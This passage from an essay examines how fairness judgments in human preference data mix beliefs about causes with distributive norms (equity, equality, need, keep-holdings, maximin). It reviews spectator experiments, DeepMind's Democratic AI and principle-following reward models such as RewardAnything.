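If 100 raters all go by equity and 60 of them think that work is the likelier cause, 60 will choose 70/30 and 40 will choose 50/50. An annotator who labels the choices by norm would report 60 per cent equity and 40 per cent equality, although nobody in the group is an egalitarian. A reward model trained on the same choices would score 70/30 about 0.4 higher than 50/50, the difference that gives a probability of 0.6 in the Bradley-Terry formula. That difference would reflect a majority opinion about what caused the gap.

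This account doesn't explain every choice. Since 50 + 20p is never below 50, no belief about work and luck could lead an equity rater to choose 40/60 over 50/50. A rater who chooses 40/60 probably cares about need, but may instead hold a belief that the example leaves out, such as that B did more of the work than A and was underpaid for it.

### An experiment with and without the facts

*Fairness and limited information*, a 2022 working paper by Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (final version 2024), provides the best evidence that differences in belief can look like differences in norms. It reports a spectator experiment, in which a third party with no stake divides real money between other people.

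The researchers sorted spectators into three types. A meritocrat wants income to follow performance, not luck. This is the closest match in this research to Deutsch's equity. An egalitarian wants equal division whatever the cause of the inequality. A libertarian, in the economists' sense, wants people to keep what they received, whatever its cause. "Libertarian" has broader political meanings, so "keep-holdings view" is a clearer name.

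The researchers hired 800 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker had 15 minutes to convert letters into numbers, using a key that changed on every screen, and earned a point for each correct screen. The researchers then added a random positive or negative number, averaging zero, to each worker's points, so final earnings combined performance with luck.

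The spectators were 425 first-year students at NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics. Each saw ten pairs of workers and divided each pair's total earnings between the two. The researchers randomly assigned some students to see each worker's earnings, performance and random number (full information), and the others to see only the earnings (limited information). Both groups knew how performance and luck varied across the workers as a whole.

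A meritocrat with limited information has to estimate performance from earnings. High earners have usually performed well, but they have also tended to be lucky, so the best estimate lies between a worker's earnings and the average performance:

expected performance = (1 − ρ) × average performance + ρ × the worker's earnings

Here ρ is the weight the spectator gives to the worker's earnings. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence, gives the correct weight. In this experiment the correct weight was about 0.56, because performance varied slightly more than luck did. Suppose the average performance is 70 points and two workers earned 90 and 50. Three meritocrats who use different weights would divide the 140 points as follows.

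| How the meritocrat treats earnings | ρ | Estimated performance | Division chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 70 and 70 | 70/70 |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.56 | 81 and 59 | 81/59 |
| Takes them at face value | 1 | 90 and 50 | 90/50 |

Someone who ignores the earnings, an error called signal neglect, assumes that both workers are average and divides equally, as an egalitarian would. Someone who takes the earnings at face value, an error called base-rate neglect, forgets that high earners tend to have had good luck and divides as someone with the keep-holdings view would. All three spectators in the table have the same fairness view and the same information.

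With full information, the students divided earnings in proportion to performance in the large majority of cases. In 29 per cent of cases they made the workers' incomes more unequal than their earnings had been, as a meritocrat would if the better worker had been very unlucky. With limited information, equal division became 6 percentage points more common and leaving the earnings unchanged 10 points more common.

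Cappelen and colleagues measured inequality as the gap between two incomes divided by their sum. On average, it was 0.01 lower with limited information, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If all the students had been meritocrats who followed Bayes' rule, it should have fallen by about 0.04. A stable average with more choices at both extremes is what one would expect if some students ignored the earnings and others took them at face value.

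Cappelen and colleagues then fitted two statistical models to the choices to estimate how many spectators held each view. One assumed that everyone with limited information followed Bayes' rule, while the other let ρ vary between spectators.

| Data and assumption | Meritocrats | Egalitarians | Keep-holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information group alone | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Both groups, everyone follows Bayes' rule | 65% | 11% | 24% |
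| Both groups, ρ varies | 81% | 4% | 15% |

Spectators were randomly assigned to receive full information, so the two groups should contain about the same mix of fairness views. When ρ is allowed to vary, the estimates nearly match those from the full-information group, where nobody had to infer anything. Assuming that everyone follows Bayes' rule lowers the estimated share of meritocrats by 16 points, apparently because the model then counts meritocrats who reasoned badly as egalitarians or as holders of the keep-holdings view. The model with varying ρ also fitted the choices significantly better, even after a correction for its four extra parameters. By its estimates, about 10 per cent of spectators ignored the earnings and 29 per cent took them at face value.

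The error also inflates the estimated chance that two spectators picked at random hold different fairness views. That chance works out at about 51 per cent from the estimates that assume Bayes' rule, but about 32 per cent from those that let ρ vary. According to the abstract of the published article, NHH's *Fairness and Limited Information* (2024), differences in how spectators revised their beliefs caused twice as much polarisation in their acceptance of inequality as differences in their fairness views.

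The researchers also asked the students with limited information to estimate each worker's performance, and paid them for accuracy. About 86 per cent had divided the money roughly in line with their estimates in at least six of the ten cases. Those who gave earnings more weight had also left more inequality in place. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because the students gave their estimates after dividing the money, and some may have adjusted an estimate to justify their division.

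These results may not fully carry over to reward models. The spectators were first-year business students in Norway, an unusual population, and they judged pairs of individual strangers who did not represent any social group. They also knew nothing about how much either worker needed the money, and none of the three types in the model divides by need. The 81 per cent is therefore the share who chose performance over equal division and existing holdings, and it does not measure how many would have stayed with performance if one worker had been poor.

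The experiment probably understates how much raters disagree about facts, though, because the students knew exactly how luck worked and how much it varied. A rater who reads about a pay gap between two groups has no such figures, and may have a very different idea from other raters of how much pay depends on effort.

### Disagreement about how to handle doubt

People can hold the same norm and accept the same probability, yet still divide money differently. Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2021) showed this in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* by telling spectators the probability instead of leaving them to estimate it.

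At George Mason University in the United States, 222 students did sums for five minutes, and researchers matched them in pairs. One student in each pair received $20 and the other received nothing. The money went either to the better performer or to the winner of a computerised coin toss. Each student then divided another pair's $20, as a spectator, in seven situations. These differed only in the probability that the high earner was the better performer, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent.

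The researchers counted as meritocrats the 76 per cent of students who gave the high earner more than half the money when that person had certainly performed better. On average, these students gave the low earner 11.5 per cent in that case, and 47.4 per cent, almost an equal split, when there was a 50 per cent chance that the high earner had performed better. Most of them moved towards equal division as the uncertainty grew, although their view of fairness had not changed.

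To explain the pattern, the researchers replaced the square in the loss with an exponent α that can differ from person to person:

loss = |share given − fair share|^α

When α is 1, an error of 20 units is twice as bad as an error of 10. As α rises, large errors become disproportionately worse, and an equal split becomes more attractive because it rules out the largest ones. The median meritocrat had an α of 2.5, but α varied widely.

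In the 70/30 example, α makes no difference to a choice between 70/30 and 50/50. Either division may turn out to be wrong by 20 units, so the rater picks the one that is more likely to be right. It matters if one of the answers recommends a compromise of 60/40, which is wrong by 10 units whatever the cause. An equity rater prefers 60/40 to 70/30 when

10^α < (1 − p) · 20^α, or equivalently 1 − p > 1/2^α

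If two raters both put the probability that the gap came from work at 0.7, the one with α = 1 chooses 70/30, because 0.3 is less than 0.5, and the one with α = 2 chooses 60/40, because 0.3 is more than 0.25. The second rater goes by equity alone and is cautious about making a large mistake, but an annotator might easily describe this rater as balancing equity against equality.

The researchers also surveyed representative samples of about 1,000 people each in the United States and Norway. Respondents read about two men, Andrew and Bob, who had done a job that carried a $200 bonus for the better performer. The researchers asked them to assume that everyone agreed on this rule and that there was a 75 per cent chance Andrew had done the better job. Only 15 per cent of respondents gave Andrew the whole bonus. On average, Americans gave him 70 per cent of it and Norwegians 64 per cent. The norm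 and the probability were the same for everyone, so the variation in the answers probably came largely from how people handle doubt.

Other questions in the surveys separated beliefs from fairness views. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that people with higher incomes have typically done a better job. Republicans averaged 6.0 and Democrats 5.1. The researchers classed respondents as meritocrats if they found it fairer for hard work and talent to determine income than for luck to do so. By this measure, 68 per cent of Republicans and 65 per cent of Democrats were meritocrats. This fits the view that political opponents often share a norm and disagree about how well incomes reflect it. The view fits differences between countries less well. Norwegians agreed less than Americans that high earners had done a better job, averaging 3.3 against 5.2, but more of them were meritocrats,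 at 80 per cent against 66. The two populations therefore seem to differ in both beliefs and norms.

### Causes and claims of need

Causes can affect judgments of need, since many people discount a need that they think the claimant brought about. The cause of the need is separate from the cause of the holdings. In the 70/30 example, the need norm supports 40/60 whether the holdings came from work or luck.

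In *Providing Public Assistance* (1993), Skitka and Tetlock describe an experiment they had published the year before. Participants decided who should receive AZT, an early drug for AIDS, and made similar decisions about organ transplants and low-income housing. In each case they read descriptions of 16 claimants, who differed in who or what was responsible for their situation, how urgent their need was and how much the help would achieve. Participants could help only 3 of the 16 under high scarcity, 13 under low scarcity, and as many as they thought fair when there was no scarcity.

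When there was not enough for everyone, both liberals and conservatives refused claimants they judged personally responsible for their plight. Among the other claimants, they helped those who needed help urgently and were likely to benefit from it. The participants considered need, but only after applying something like the accountability principle.

The same reasoning can change a choice in the 70/30 example. B needs 60 units and A needs 40. Suppose a rater believes that 20 of the units B needs result from B's own choices, and disregards them. The needs that count are then 40 each, so dividing by need gives 50/50. A second rater, who thinks B was unfortunate, arrives at 40/60. An annotator would probably label the first choice as equality, although both raters went by need.

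Someone who says "they brought it on themselves" may only be expressing dislike for a group in a more respectable way. Skitka and Tetlock review research on reactions to AIDS patients, many of whom were gay men. In most of the studies, hostility to gay people no longer predicted these reactions once the researchers took into account how the patients had caught the disease. In at least one study, it still did. On balance, the evidence suggests that beliefs about responsibility had their own influence, but it doesn't rule out that some raters are expressing dislike.

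National differences in attitudes to welfare also shrink when people know the cause of a claimant's need. *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2014) reports an experiment in which about 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Denmark read about a man on welfare. One group learned nothing else about him. A second learned that he had always worked, had lost his job through an injury at work and was keen to find another. A third learned that he was lazy and could not be bothered to look for a job. Everyone then said whether the rules on who can receive welfare should be stricter for people like him.

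Among people who learned nothing else, Americans favoured stricter rules more than Danes did. Americans also more often associated welfare recipients with laziness, while Danes more often thought of them as unlucky. Among people who read either of the fuller descriptions, the difference between the countries disappeared. Both groups wanted to help the injured man and opposed helping the lazy one.

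The bare description is the most relevant one for a developer because it resembles a prompt that states a disparity without its cause. Americans and Danes seem to have filled in the cause from stereotypes common in their own countries. If raters do the same, a dataset with raters from several countries could show an apparent difference in norms that would disappear if two extra sentences in the prompt explained the cause.

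The fuller descriptions in the experiment combined the reason the man was out of work with his work history and his eagerness to find a job, so the results don't show that agreement on causes alone produces agreement on welfare. Aarøe and Petersen put most weight on motivation. They argue that people evolved to share with those who would return the favour, and therefore consider whether a claimant is willing to give something back. If they are right, raters might treat two equally unlucky groups differently when only one seems to be making an effort now. The two countries can also have the same average while people within each country disagree, and such one-sided descriptions may leave little room for disagreement.

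### Disagreement when everyone knows the facts

People still disagree when they all know the cause, so they don't disagree only about causes. When the students at NHH could see each worker's performance and luck, an estimated 19 per cent of them still did not divide by performance. In the experiment on AZT, transplants and housing, liberals and conservatives read the same descriptions and made similar choices under scarcity. But when there was enough for everyone, liberals helped all the claimants, while conservatives still refused those who were responsible for their own need.

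Skitka and Tetlock looked for the reasons in three further studies. They concluded that conservatives wanted to punish people who had violated social norms and to deter free riders, while liberals tried to avoid decisions that put a monetary value on lives. None of these motives is a belief about what caused the need. These findings seriously challenge the view that norms hardly differ between people. They are compatible with the weaker claim that most of the disagreement is over facts, which the estimates from NHH suggest for one population.

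The modest claim also implies that better information should usually bring judgments closer together, and there is some evidence that it can. Konow (2005), in *Blind Spots*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that, under certain conditions, more information made claims about fairness less biased and less widely dispersed, both among impartial spectators and among people with a stake. Information does not always have this effect, because people also use it selectively to support their own side.

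A harder problem for the view is deciding what counts as a fact. The accountability principle depends on separating what people can influence from what they cannot, and talent is hard to classify this way. In the American and Norwegian surveys by Cappelen and colleagues, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how fair it is for various factors to determine income. Hard work averaged 8.4, talent 6.4 and luck 3.2. Two people may agree that a gifted programmer was born with an unusual aptitude and still disagree about whether the programmer deserves a higher salary. Konow would say that they classify talent differently. But no further information about the programmer would settle the disagreement, so it seems to be moral. If defenders of the view treat every dispute about classification as factual, the accountability principle will fit any choice, which was Deutsch's complaint about equity theory.

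Research on hiring illustrates how the two kinds of disagreement can be mixed together. In five studies with 3,318 participants, Goya-Tocchetto, Kay and Payne (2024), in *Can selecting the most qualified candidate be unfair?*, found that learning about applicants' social and economic advantages and disadvantages made people see selection by merit as less fair and increased their support for programmes to promote socioeconomic diversity. Information changed these judgments, as the view predicts, but it could do so only for people who were willing to consider how applicants had acquired their qualifications. Someone who thinks an employer should consider only the qualifications themselves could accept the same facts and not change position.

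Beliefs about causes may also depend on what people want to be true. In *Fair Shares*, some students divided the joint account between themselves and a partner after Konow had told them that the difference in credits was completely arbitrary. They then divided another account between two strangers, one of whom had the same high credit as they did. Konow assumed that the share they gave this stranger would show what they had come to believe was fair for themselves. He concluded that self-deception explained a substantial part of their unfairness. They had adjusted their idea of a fair share in their own favour despite knowing the true cause of the difference. Raters should be less prone to this, unless they belong to one of the groups in the prompt.

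Self-interest can also affect beliefs about the cause. In a large survey experiment in the United States, *Misperceiving economic success* (2025) found that receiving economic rewards changed people's beliefs about whether success depends on effort or luck, and that these beliefs affected how much inequality they accepted. Because the experiment itself produced the differences in belief, their effect on accepted inequality is among the more direct evidence that causal beliefs influence fairness judgments. The effect of rewards on belief suggests that a rater's causal belief may partly reflect the rater's own position in life, in which case a sentence in a prompt may not be enough to change it.

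Among the NHH students who saw exactly how much of each worker's earnings came from luck, the largest group of dissenters was the estimated 15 per cent who held the keep-holdings view. Mistaken beliefs about what caused the earnings cannot explain their choices, because the researchers had told them. Their view also does not match equity, equality or need.

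## The view that three norms are too few

A spectator who leaves a lucky winner's earnings alone is following a rule that philosophers have defended. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received from a willing giver, however unequal the result. His best-known example starts from any distribution of wealth that seems fair. Basketball fans each choose to drop a little money into a box for the player Wilt Chamberlain, and by the end of the season he is far richer than everyone else.

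James Konow put a version of this story to 137 people, with Michael Jordan earning $25 million from a million fans. He asked them to imagine that they had first redistributed the world's wealth as they thought fairest. Of these people, 41 per cent called Jordan's earnings fair. Some of them may have been applying equity, because they thought Jordan's skill earned him the money, so the 15 per cent estimate from NHH is a better measure of support for the keep-holdings view.

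If someone with this view chooses 70/30 after luck, an annotator with only three labels would probably record the choice as equity.

### The size of the total and the position of the worst-off

Deutsch's formulas compare shares without accounting for amounts. Divisions of 50/50 and 40/40 both satisfy equality, yet almost everyone would prefer 50/50. This problem doesn't appear in the 70/30 example because the total is always 100, but real advice about wages, taxes or schooling often changes how much there is to divide.

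Suppose that three policies would leave groups A and B with the following amounts.

| Policy (A/B) | Total | Smaller holding | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 70/55 | 125 | 55 | 56% |
| 90/45 | 135 | 45 | 67% |

A rater who cares about efficiency, meaning the largest total, chooses 90/45. A rater who wants the worst-off group to have as much as possible chooses 70/55. Economists call the second rater's rule maximin. Its best-known form is John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

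The norm-structured reward cannot represent the maximin rater if it scores each policy by how close A's percentage share comes to each norm's ideal. After work, 70/55 beats 50/50 only if the weight on equity exceeds the other two weights combined, but then 90/45 beats 70/55. No weights make 70/55 the favourite, so a rater who always chose it would seem to be making mistakes.

If the model penalised squared distances instead, 70/55 could win, but the model would then represent the rater as balancing equity against equality. It would also fail on a choice between 70/55 and 56/44. A's share is 56 per cent in both, so any score based on shares alone predicts that raters will split evenly. A need norm that counted unmet needs would rank 70/55 higher here, but would rank the two equally once both groups had enough.

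People seem to consider the total when they judge fairness. Konow described a government that could give two farmers separate tracts of land, on which they would grow 150 and 90 bushels of wheat, or have them share the better tract and grow 100 each. Of 104 people, 62 per cent called the unequal but more productive policy fair. James Andreoni and John Miller had 176 people divide money with a stranger at varying rates of exchange. About 22 per cent tended to maximise the combined total, and 30 per cent tended to equalise the two amounts.

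The evidence for maximin is weaker. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five students agree on a rule for distributing income before they learned which income class each would join. Only one of 81 groups chose the difference principle, which applies maximin to income. The great majority chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, which combines efficiency with something like need.

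### Envy, procedure and the starting point

A division is free of envy if nobody would rather have someone else's share. When the good is money and everyone wants more of it, only equal shares pass this test, so in the 70/30 example it gives the same answer as equality. When people value different things, an unequal division can also be free of envy.

Konow tested a case in which neither of two employees wants the other's bonus. Chris, who is blind, works much harder than Pat, who is a vegetarian, but Chris receives a $2 hamburger coupon and Pat a $2,000 television. Of 260 people, 90 per cent called the bonuses unfair. Equity explains their answer and the absence of envy does not, so envy gives little reason to add to Deutsch's three norms.

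Fair procedure is harder to accommodate. None of the three formulas can score an answer that only recommends that the two groups negotiate, vote or draw lots, because it doesn't recommend a division. Paul Anand surveyed 130 British voters and concluded that people find procedures fairer when these give them more participation, freedom and information. But a neutral procedure does not make every outcome acceptable. Konow described a shop owner who offered to raise the wages of two equally productive employees from $7 an hour, one to $8 and the other to $12, with a coin toss to decide who got which. Both employees accepted, but 86 per cent of 142 people called the terms unfair.

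People also judge a change against what came before it. In 1986 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians about a shop that paid an employee $9 an hour after the market wage had fallen to $7. 83 per cent thought it unfair to cut the employee's pay to $7, but only 27 per cent thought it unfair to pay a replacement $7 after the employee left. The job and the final wage are the same in both cases, and Deutsch's norms as written apply only to the final division. A rater who refuses to move from 70/30 to 50/50 may similarly object to taking 20 units from A, and might choose 50/50 if nobody held the units yet.

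### Konow's four families

In 2003 Konow sorted theories of justice into four families and drew a principle from three of them.

| Family | Principle | Ideas that belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and need | Meet everyone's basic needs equally | Deutsch's equality and need, maximin |
| Utilitarianism and welfare economics | Make the total as large as possible | Efficiency, absence of envy |
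| Equity and desert | Reward people in proportion to what they can influence | Deutsch's equity, Nozick's theory |
| Context | None | Starting points, procedure, the choice of whom to compare |

Context has no principle of its own because it determines how the others apply. It determines whom to compare, which facts matter and how much weight each principle gets. Konow found, for example, that 70 per cent of respondents called a chief executive's $9 million salary fair when told it was typical for such executives, but only 43 per cent did when told it was 300 times the average worker's pay at the same company.

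Konow also has three principles, but he includes efficiency instead of equality. He thinks equal division is what the other principles recommend when people are alike in the relevant ways, or a convenient default when nobody knows whether they are. He suggests that friends split a restaurant bill equally largely to avoid the trouble and pettiness of working out who owes what. In two American surveys from the 1980s, only 3 and 7 per cent of respondents favoured equal or nearly equal incomes. Similarly, an estimated 4 per cent of the NHH students were egalitarians.

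Konow's case against equality matters less to a developer than to a theorist. He could say that Rebecca Curtis's friendly pairs chose equal pay out of friendliness rather than fairness, but a reward model learns from the choice whatever the motive.

His distinction between what is fair and what people prefer matters more. Lisa Ordóñez and Barbara Mellers asked 150 students to compare imaginary societies. The students gave the most weight to how closely pay followed work when judging which society was fairer, but to the minimum salary, and then the average, when judging which would be better to live in. Developers usually ask raters which answer is better, so efficiency and need may influence preference data more than surveys about fairness would suggest.

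### A rule that learned from votes

The closest existing case of a system trained on human votes about distribution is DeepMind's Democratic AI, which Koster, Balaguer and their co-workers described in 2022. The method searches for the way of dividing money that wins the most votes.

Four players play an investment game. In each of ten rounds, every player receives some coins, called an endowment, and chooses how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. Under equal division, each contributed coin returns 1.6 coins to the group but only 0.4 to its contributor, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing. One player, chosen at random as the "head", always receives 10 coins per round. The other three receive endowments equal to one another's, ranging from 2 to 10 coins depending on the version of the game.

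The researchers started with three standard rules. Suppose the head has 10 coins and contributes 5, and the others have 4 coins each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for payment | Head receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
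| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of endowment contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The "libertarian" rule is closer to Deutsch's equity than to the view that people should keep what they hold, because it pays people in proportion to what they contribute. But it lets the head profit from a larger endowment gained by luck.

In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. When endowments were unequal under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the head player did not. A rule affects how much players contribute, so to be popular it has to do more than divide a given fund well.

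Training a rule on live players would have been slow and expensive. The researchers instead used data from pilot games to train neural networks to imitate human players. Another network then tried out rules on these simulated players and adjusted itself to win more of their votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data to the training data and repeated the process.

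In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. Another 736 people compared the learned rule with one trained on simulated players that maximised only their own returns.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
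| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |

The vote between the learned rule and the liberal egalitarian rule was close. Where endowments were most unequal, the learned rule won 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from half. It did better against human referees, with 62.4 per cent of 244 new players preferring it. The referees had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won.

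The learned rule pays players largely according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. This is clearly not equality, and it is not plain equity either, because a head who contributes more coins than anyone else can receive the smallest payment, as in the last row of the example.

A defender of Deutsch could reply that the relevant contribution is the fraction of the endowment a player gives. Konow's accountability principle supports this, since players control how much of their endowment they give but not how large it is. The cutoff is harder to reconcile with equity. Under proportional payment, a player who gives 40 per cent of an endowment receives half as much as one with the same endowment who gives 80 per cent. Under the learned rule, the first player receives almost nothing. The cutoff punishes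 free riders and helps to keep the fund large, so it seems to serve efficiency.

Players had their own money at stake, so their votes do not show that they found the rule fair. In pilot games, a player's own payout relative to endowment best predicted their vote, and the simulated players voted on that basis alone. When endowments were unequal, about 77 per cent of the poorer players preferred the learned rule to the libertarian one, compared with about 22 per cent of the heads. Raters who judge a disparity between two groups usually gain nothing from either answer, so their choices might favour a different rule.

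*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this line of research, describes two later versions of the method. One starts from a random rule and improves it through repeated cycles of human votes and imitation, without any rival rules from the researchers. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. The other version trains the rule slowly while simulated players adapt to it quickly, and the resulting rule also worked with real players.

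Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that models of human players can be unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and that the same behaviour can fit more than one account of what players want. They also warn that majority voting may override legitimate minority views. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons could similarly learn the most common norm and give little weight to the rest.

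### Which notions people accept for themselves

Computer scientists who study fair division have tested a different list of norms. For *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked each to imagine being one of four pirates sharing ten treasures. Each participant judged ten divisions for a fixed payment of one dollar. The pirates valued the treasures differently, so an envy-free division was not necessarily an equal one.

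The main alternative to absence of envy was a fair-share test, which requires each pirate to receive a share they value at no less than a quarter of the whole treasure. Researchers in this field call the test "proportionality", but it ignores contribution and is closer to Deutsch's equality than to equity. The study also included weaker versions of both tests, because indivisible goods cannot always be divided in a way that satisfies them exactly.

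Participants found their own bundle acceptable 85 per cent of the time when the division passed the fair-share test, and 78 per cent when one more item would have brought their bundle up to a fair share. The difference was not statistically significant. Envy-free divisions had the highest approval overall. Their advantage over divisions that passed the fair-share test was significant when participants chose whether to keep their bundle or swap it for another pirate's, but not when they said whether their bundle was acceptable.

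This sensitivity to wording is relevant to reward models because a preference pair requires a comparison, as the swap question did. That format might make comparisons between groups more prominent than a question about whether each group has enough would. But the study can't show how impartial raters would respond, because participants judged their own bundles. They took 85 per cent of the swaps that would benefit them at another pirate's expense when they saw only their own values for the treasures, and 72 per cent when they could also see how the others valued the bundles.

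Hosseini and colleagues also cite better evidence for maximin than the experiments on income rules provide. In a study by Vael Gates and co-workers, people choosing one item for several recipients with different tastes consistently picked the item that was best for the least satisfied recipient. A set of norms that works for incomes may therefore leave out something important when an answer recommends a single policy for everyone.

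### How many misfits are too many

Defenders of the three norms can accept all these examples and still keep the scheme, because a classification is useful if it covers most cases. Each extra norm gives annotators another chance to disagree and requires more prompts to separate its weight from those of the other norms. If raters seldom choose by envy or maximin, a developer loses little by ignoring them.

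Many choices that seem to need a new norm may also be mixtures of old ones. Koster and Balaguer wrote their standard rules as special cases of a formula with two adjustable numbers:

payout = v × (relative part) + (1 − v) × (absolute part)

The absolute part is based on the number of coins each player contributed, and the relative part on the fraction of their endowment they contributed. Within each part, a second number, w, sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution rather than the others' average. The libertarian rule has w = 1 and v = 0, and the liberal egalitarian rule has w = 1 and v = 1. With four players, w = 1/4 and v = 0 gives equal shares. Values in between give mixed rules.

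The researchers ran a tournament in which simulated players voted between rules from this family, and the liberal egalitarian rule did best. The learned rule could take forms outside the family, yet it won only 54.5 per cent of human votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. In this game, then, limiting the choice to mixtures of a few simple principles made the best available rule only slightly less popular.

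The norm-structured reward mixes norms in the same way, and a developer could add a term for the total or for the smaller holding. But each added term lets the formula fit more choices, whether or not it describes how raters think. Deutsch's predictions about firms, friends and hospitals would not cover the new terms. A fair test would be to estimate the weights from some prompts and check whether they predict choices on others.

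No study seems to have set a limit on how many unclassifiable choices are too many for the three-norm scheme. Counting them requires prompts that offer a choice outside the three norms. In the 70/30 example, the gap must therefore come from luck, because if it came from work, every choice would fit one of the norms. When the gap comes from luck, raters who chose at random among the three divisions would pick 70/30, the one that fits no norm, a third of the time.

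A reasonable limit on misfits is about a fifth of choices in prompts like these, which state the causes and needs. Suppose annotators force every misfit into one of the three labels and report 50 per cent equity, 30 per cent need and 20 per cent equality. If a fifth of all choices were misfits and all were labelled equity, the true share of equity would be 30 per cent, the same as need, so the developer could not tell which norm was most common. Below about a tenth, misfits would be hard to distinguish from carelessness.

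A share of misfits below the limit of a fifth should also count against the scheme if the misfits follow a single rule and that rule is more common than one of the three norms. At NHH, an estimated 15 per cent held the keep-holdings view, nearly four times the 4 per cent who were egalitarians. The study did not test need, but on its figures a developer who has a label for equality should also have one for keeping holdings as they are.

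## The view that the norm should be written down, not inferred from raters

Labelling raters' choices by norm, however many labels are used, can at best show a developer what raters think is fair, not whether they are right. Another view is that the developer should choose and publish a norm, then establish the cause of a disparity like any other fact. The case for this draws on research into school choice, causal statistics and AI training.

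### How a false belief becomes part of a reward

In the earlier example, 100 raters all go by equity, and 60 of them think that work is the more likely cause of the gap. A reward model trained on their choices scores 70/30 about 0.4 higher than 50/50. If payroll records show that the two groups did the same amount of work, 50/50 is the fair division under equity, the norm all 100 raters hold. The reward model still scores 70/30 higher, and a language model trained on it will learn to recommend 70/30.

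The 60 raters should change their minds if someone showed them the records. The raters' belief can't be corrected separately in the reward model, because the model's score combines it with the norm in one number. A developer who inspected the score would see a preference for 70/30 and could easily mistake it for a value.

Raters' beliefs about effort may also be prejudiced. When they aren't told why someone is worse off, Americans and Danes seem to assume a cause based on national stereotypes, and in some experiments people's beliefs about effort differ by the sex of the person who falls behind. If raters wrongly think that group B is lazy, their choices will look like a sincere commitment to rewarding contribution.

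Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that preferences can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating, and that strong public support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just. Neuman treats preferences as evidence about how a system should behave, not as the final standard. This argument is strongest when the raters are mistaken about something that records could settle. It is weaker against a rater who reads the records and still chooses 70/30, because that rater holds a different norm. A written norm would overrule that rater, and the developer would need a moral argument for doing so.

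### School choice in San Francisco

Satisfying preferences can work against distributive justice even when the procedure works as designed. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, use San Francisco's public school assignment system to argue this. From 2011, families ranked schools, and an algorithm satisfied the rankings as efficiently as it could within each school's capacity. The district hoped for diverse classrooms and equitable access to good schools, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

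Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and analysed the district's policy documents. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a few schools reputed to be the best, which often had more white and well-off pupils. Parents without a car, or without time to drive, could not use many of the 72 elementary schools on the list because there were too few school bus routes. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, which nobody could ask for by ranking existing schools.

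The district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools. Most of those eligible got their first choice, yet many still enrolled in under-served schools. Even if every child in the city had received their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income, so a better algorithm for satisfying the rankings would not have achieved what the district wanted.

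A preference pair gives a rater even fewer options than a list of schools gives a parent. If both answers leave a gap between groups unchanged, a rater who wants to close it can't express that preference, and fitting the choices more accurately won't recover it. The parallel is limited, though, because parents choose for their own children and most raters have nothing at stake.

Robertson and Salehi still think collecting preferences can build trust when people have roughly equal power and resources. They also suggest asking families how much they care about factors such as distance and language programmes, or letting them help decide which children get priority. The equivalent for a reward model would be to ask people which norm should apply in a hospital or a firm, instead of inferring the norm from their choices between answers.

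### How a written norm enters training

In the norm-structured reward, the developer estimates the weights on equity, equality and need from raters' choices. With a written norm, the developer sets the weights by hand. To apply them to ordinary prose, a developer could use a principle-following reward model, which reads the norm along with the prompt and the answer:

score = S(P, Q, X)

The same answers to a prompt can rank differently when the written principle changes. If the gap came from work, according to the prompt, a 70/30 split should score highest under "divide in proportion to contribution" and a 40/60 split under "divide according to need".

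Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a reward model of this kind in four steps.

1. They wrote 200 principles, and set aside 50 of them for testing.
2. Several language models answered prompts while trying to follow a given principle, which produced answers that followed it more or less well.
3. Four other language models scored and ranked the answers by how well they followed the principle. An algorithm combined the four rankings into one, keeping only comparisons that enough of the judges supported.
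4. The reward model practised on about 4,000 such rankings by reinforcement learning. It wrote out its reasoning, then scored and ranked the answers, and earned more the closer it came to the judges' ranking. Reversing two answers of very different quality cost it more than reversing two similar ones.

For the test set, two people also checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 that both accepted. RewardAnything ordered 81.9 per cent of pairs correctly on these unfamiliar principles. Practice alone can't explain this, because the model it started from scored 71.3 per cent, and a version trained and tested without any principles scored 67.4 per cent. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 82.5 per cent. On RM-Bench, an established test of reward models, RewardAnything scored 86.4 per cent overall when given the principle of putting factual accuracy above style and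 length.

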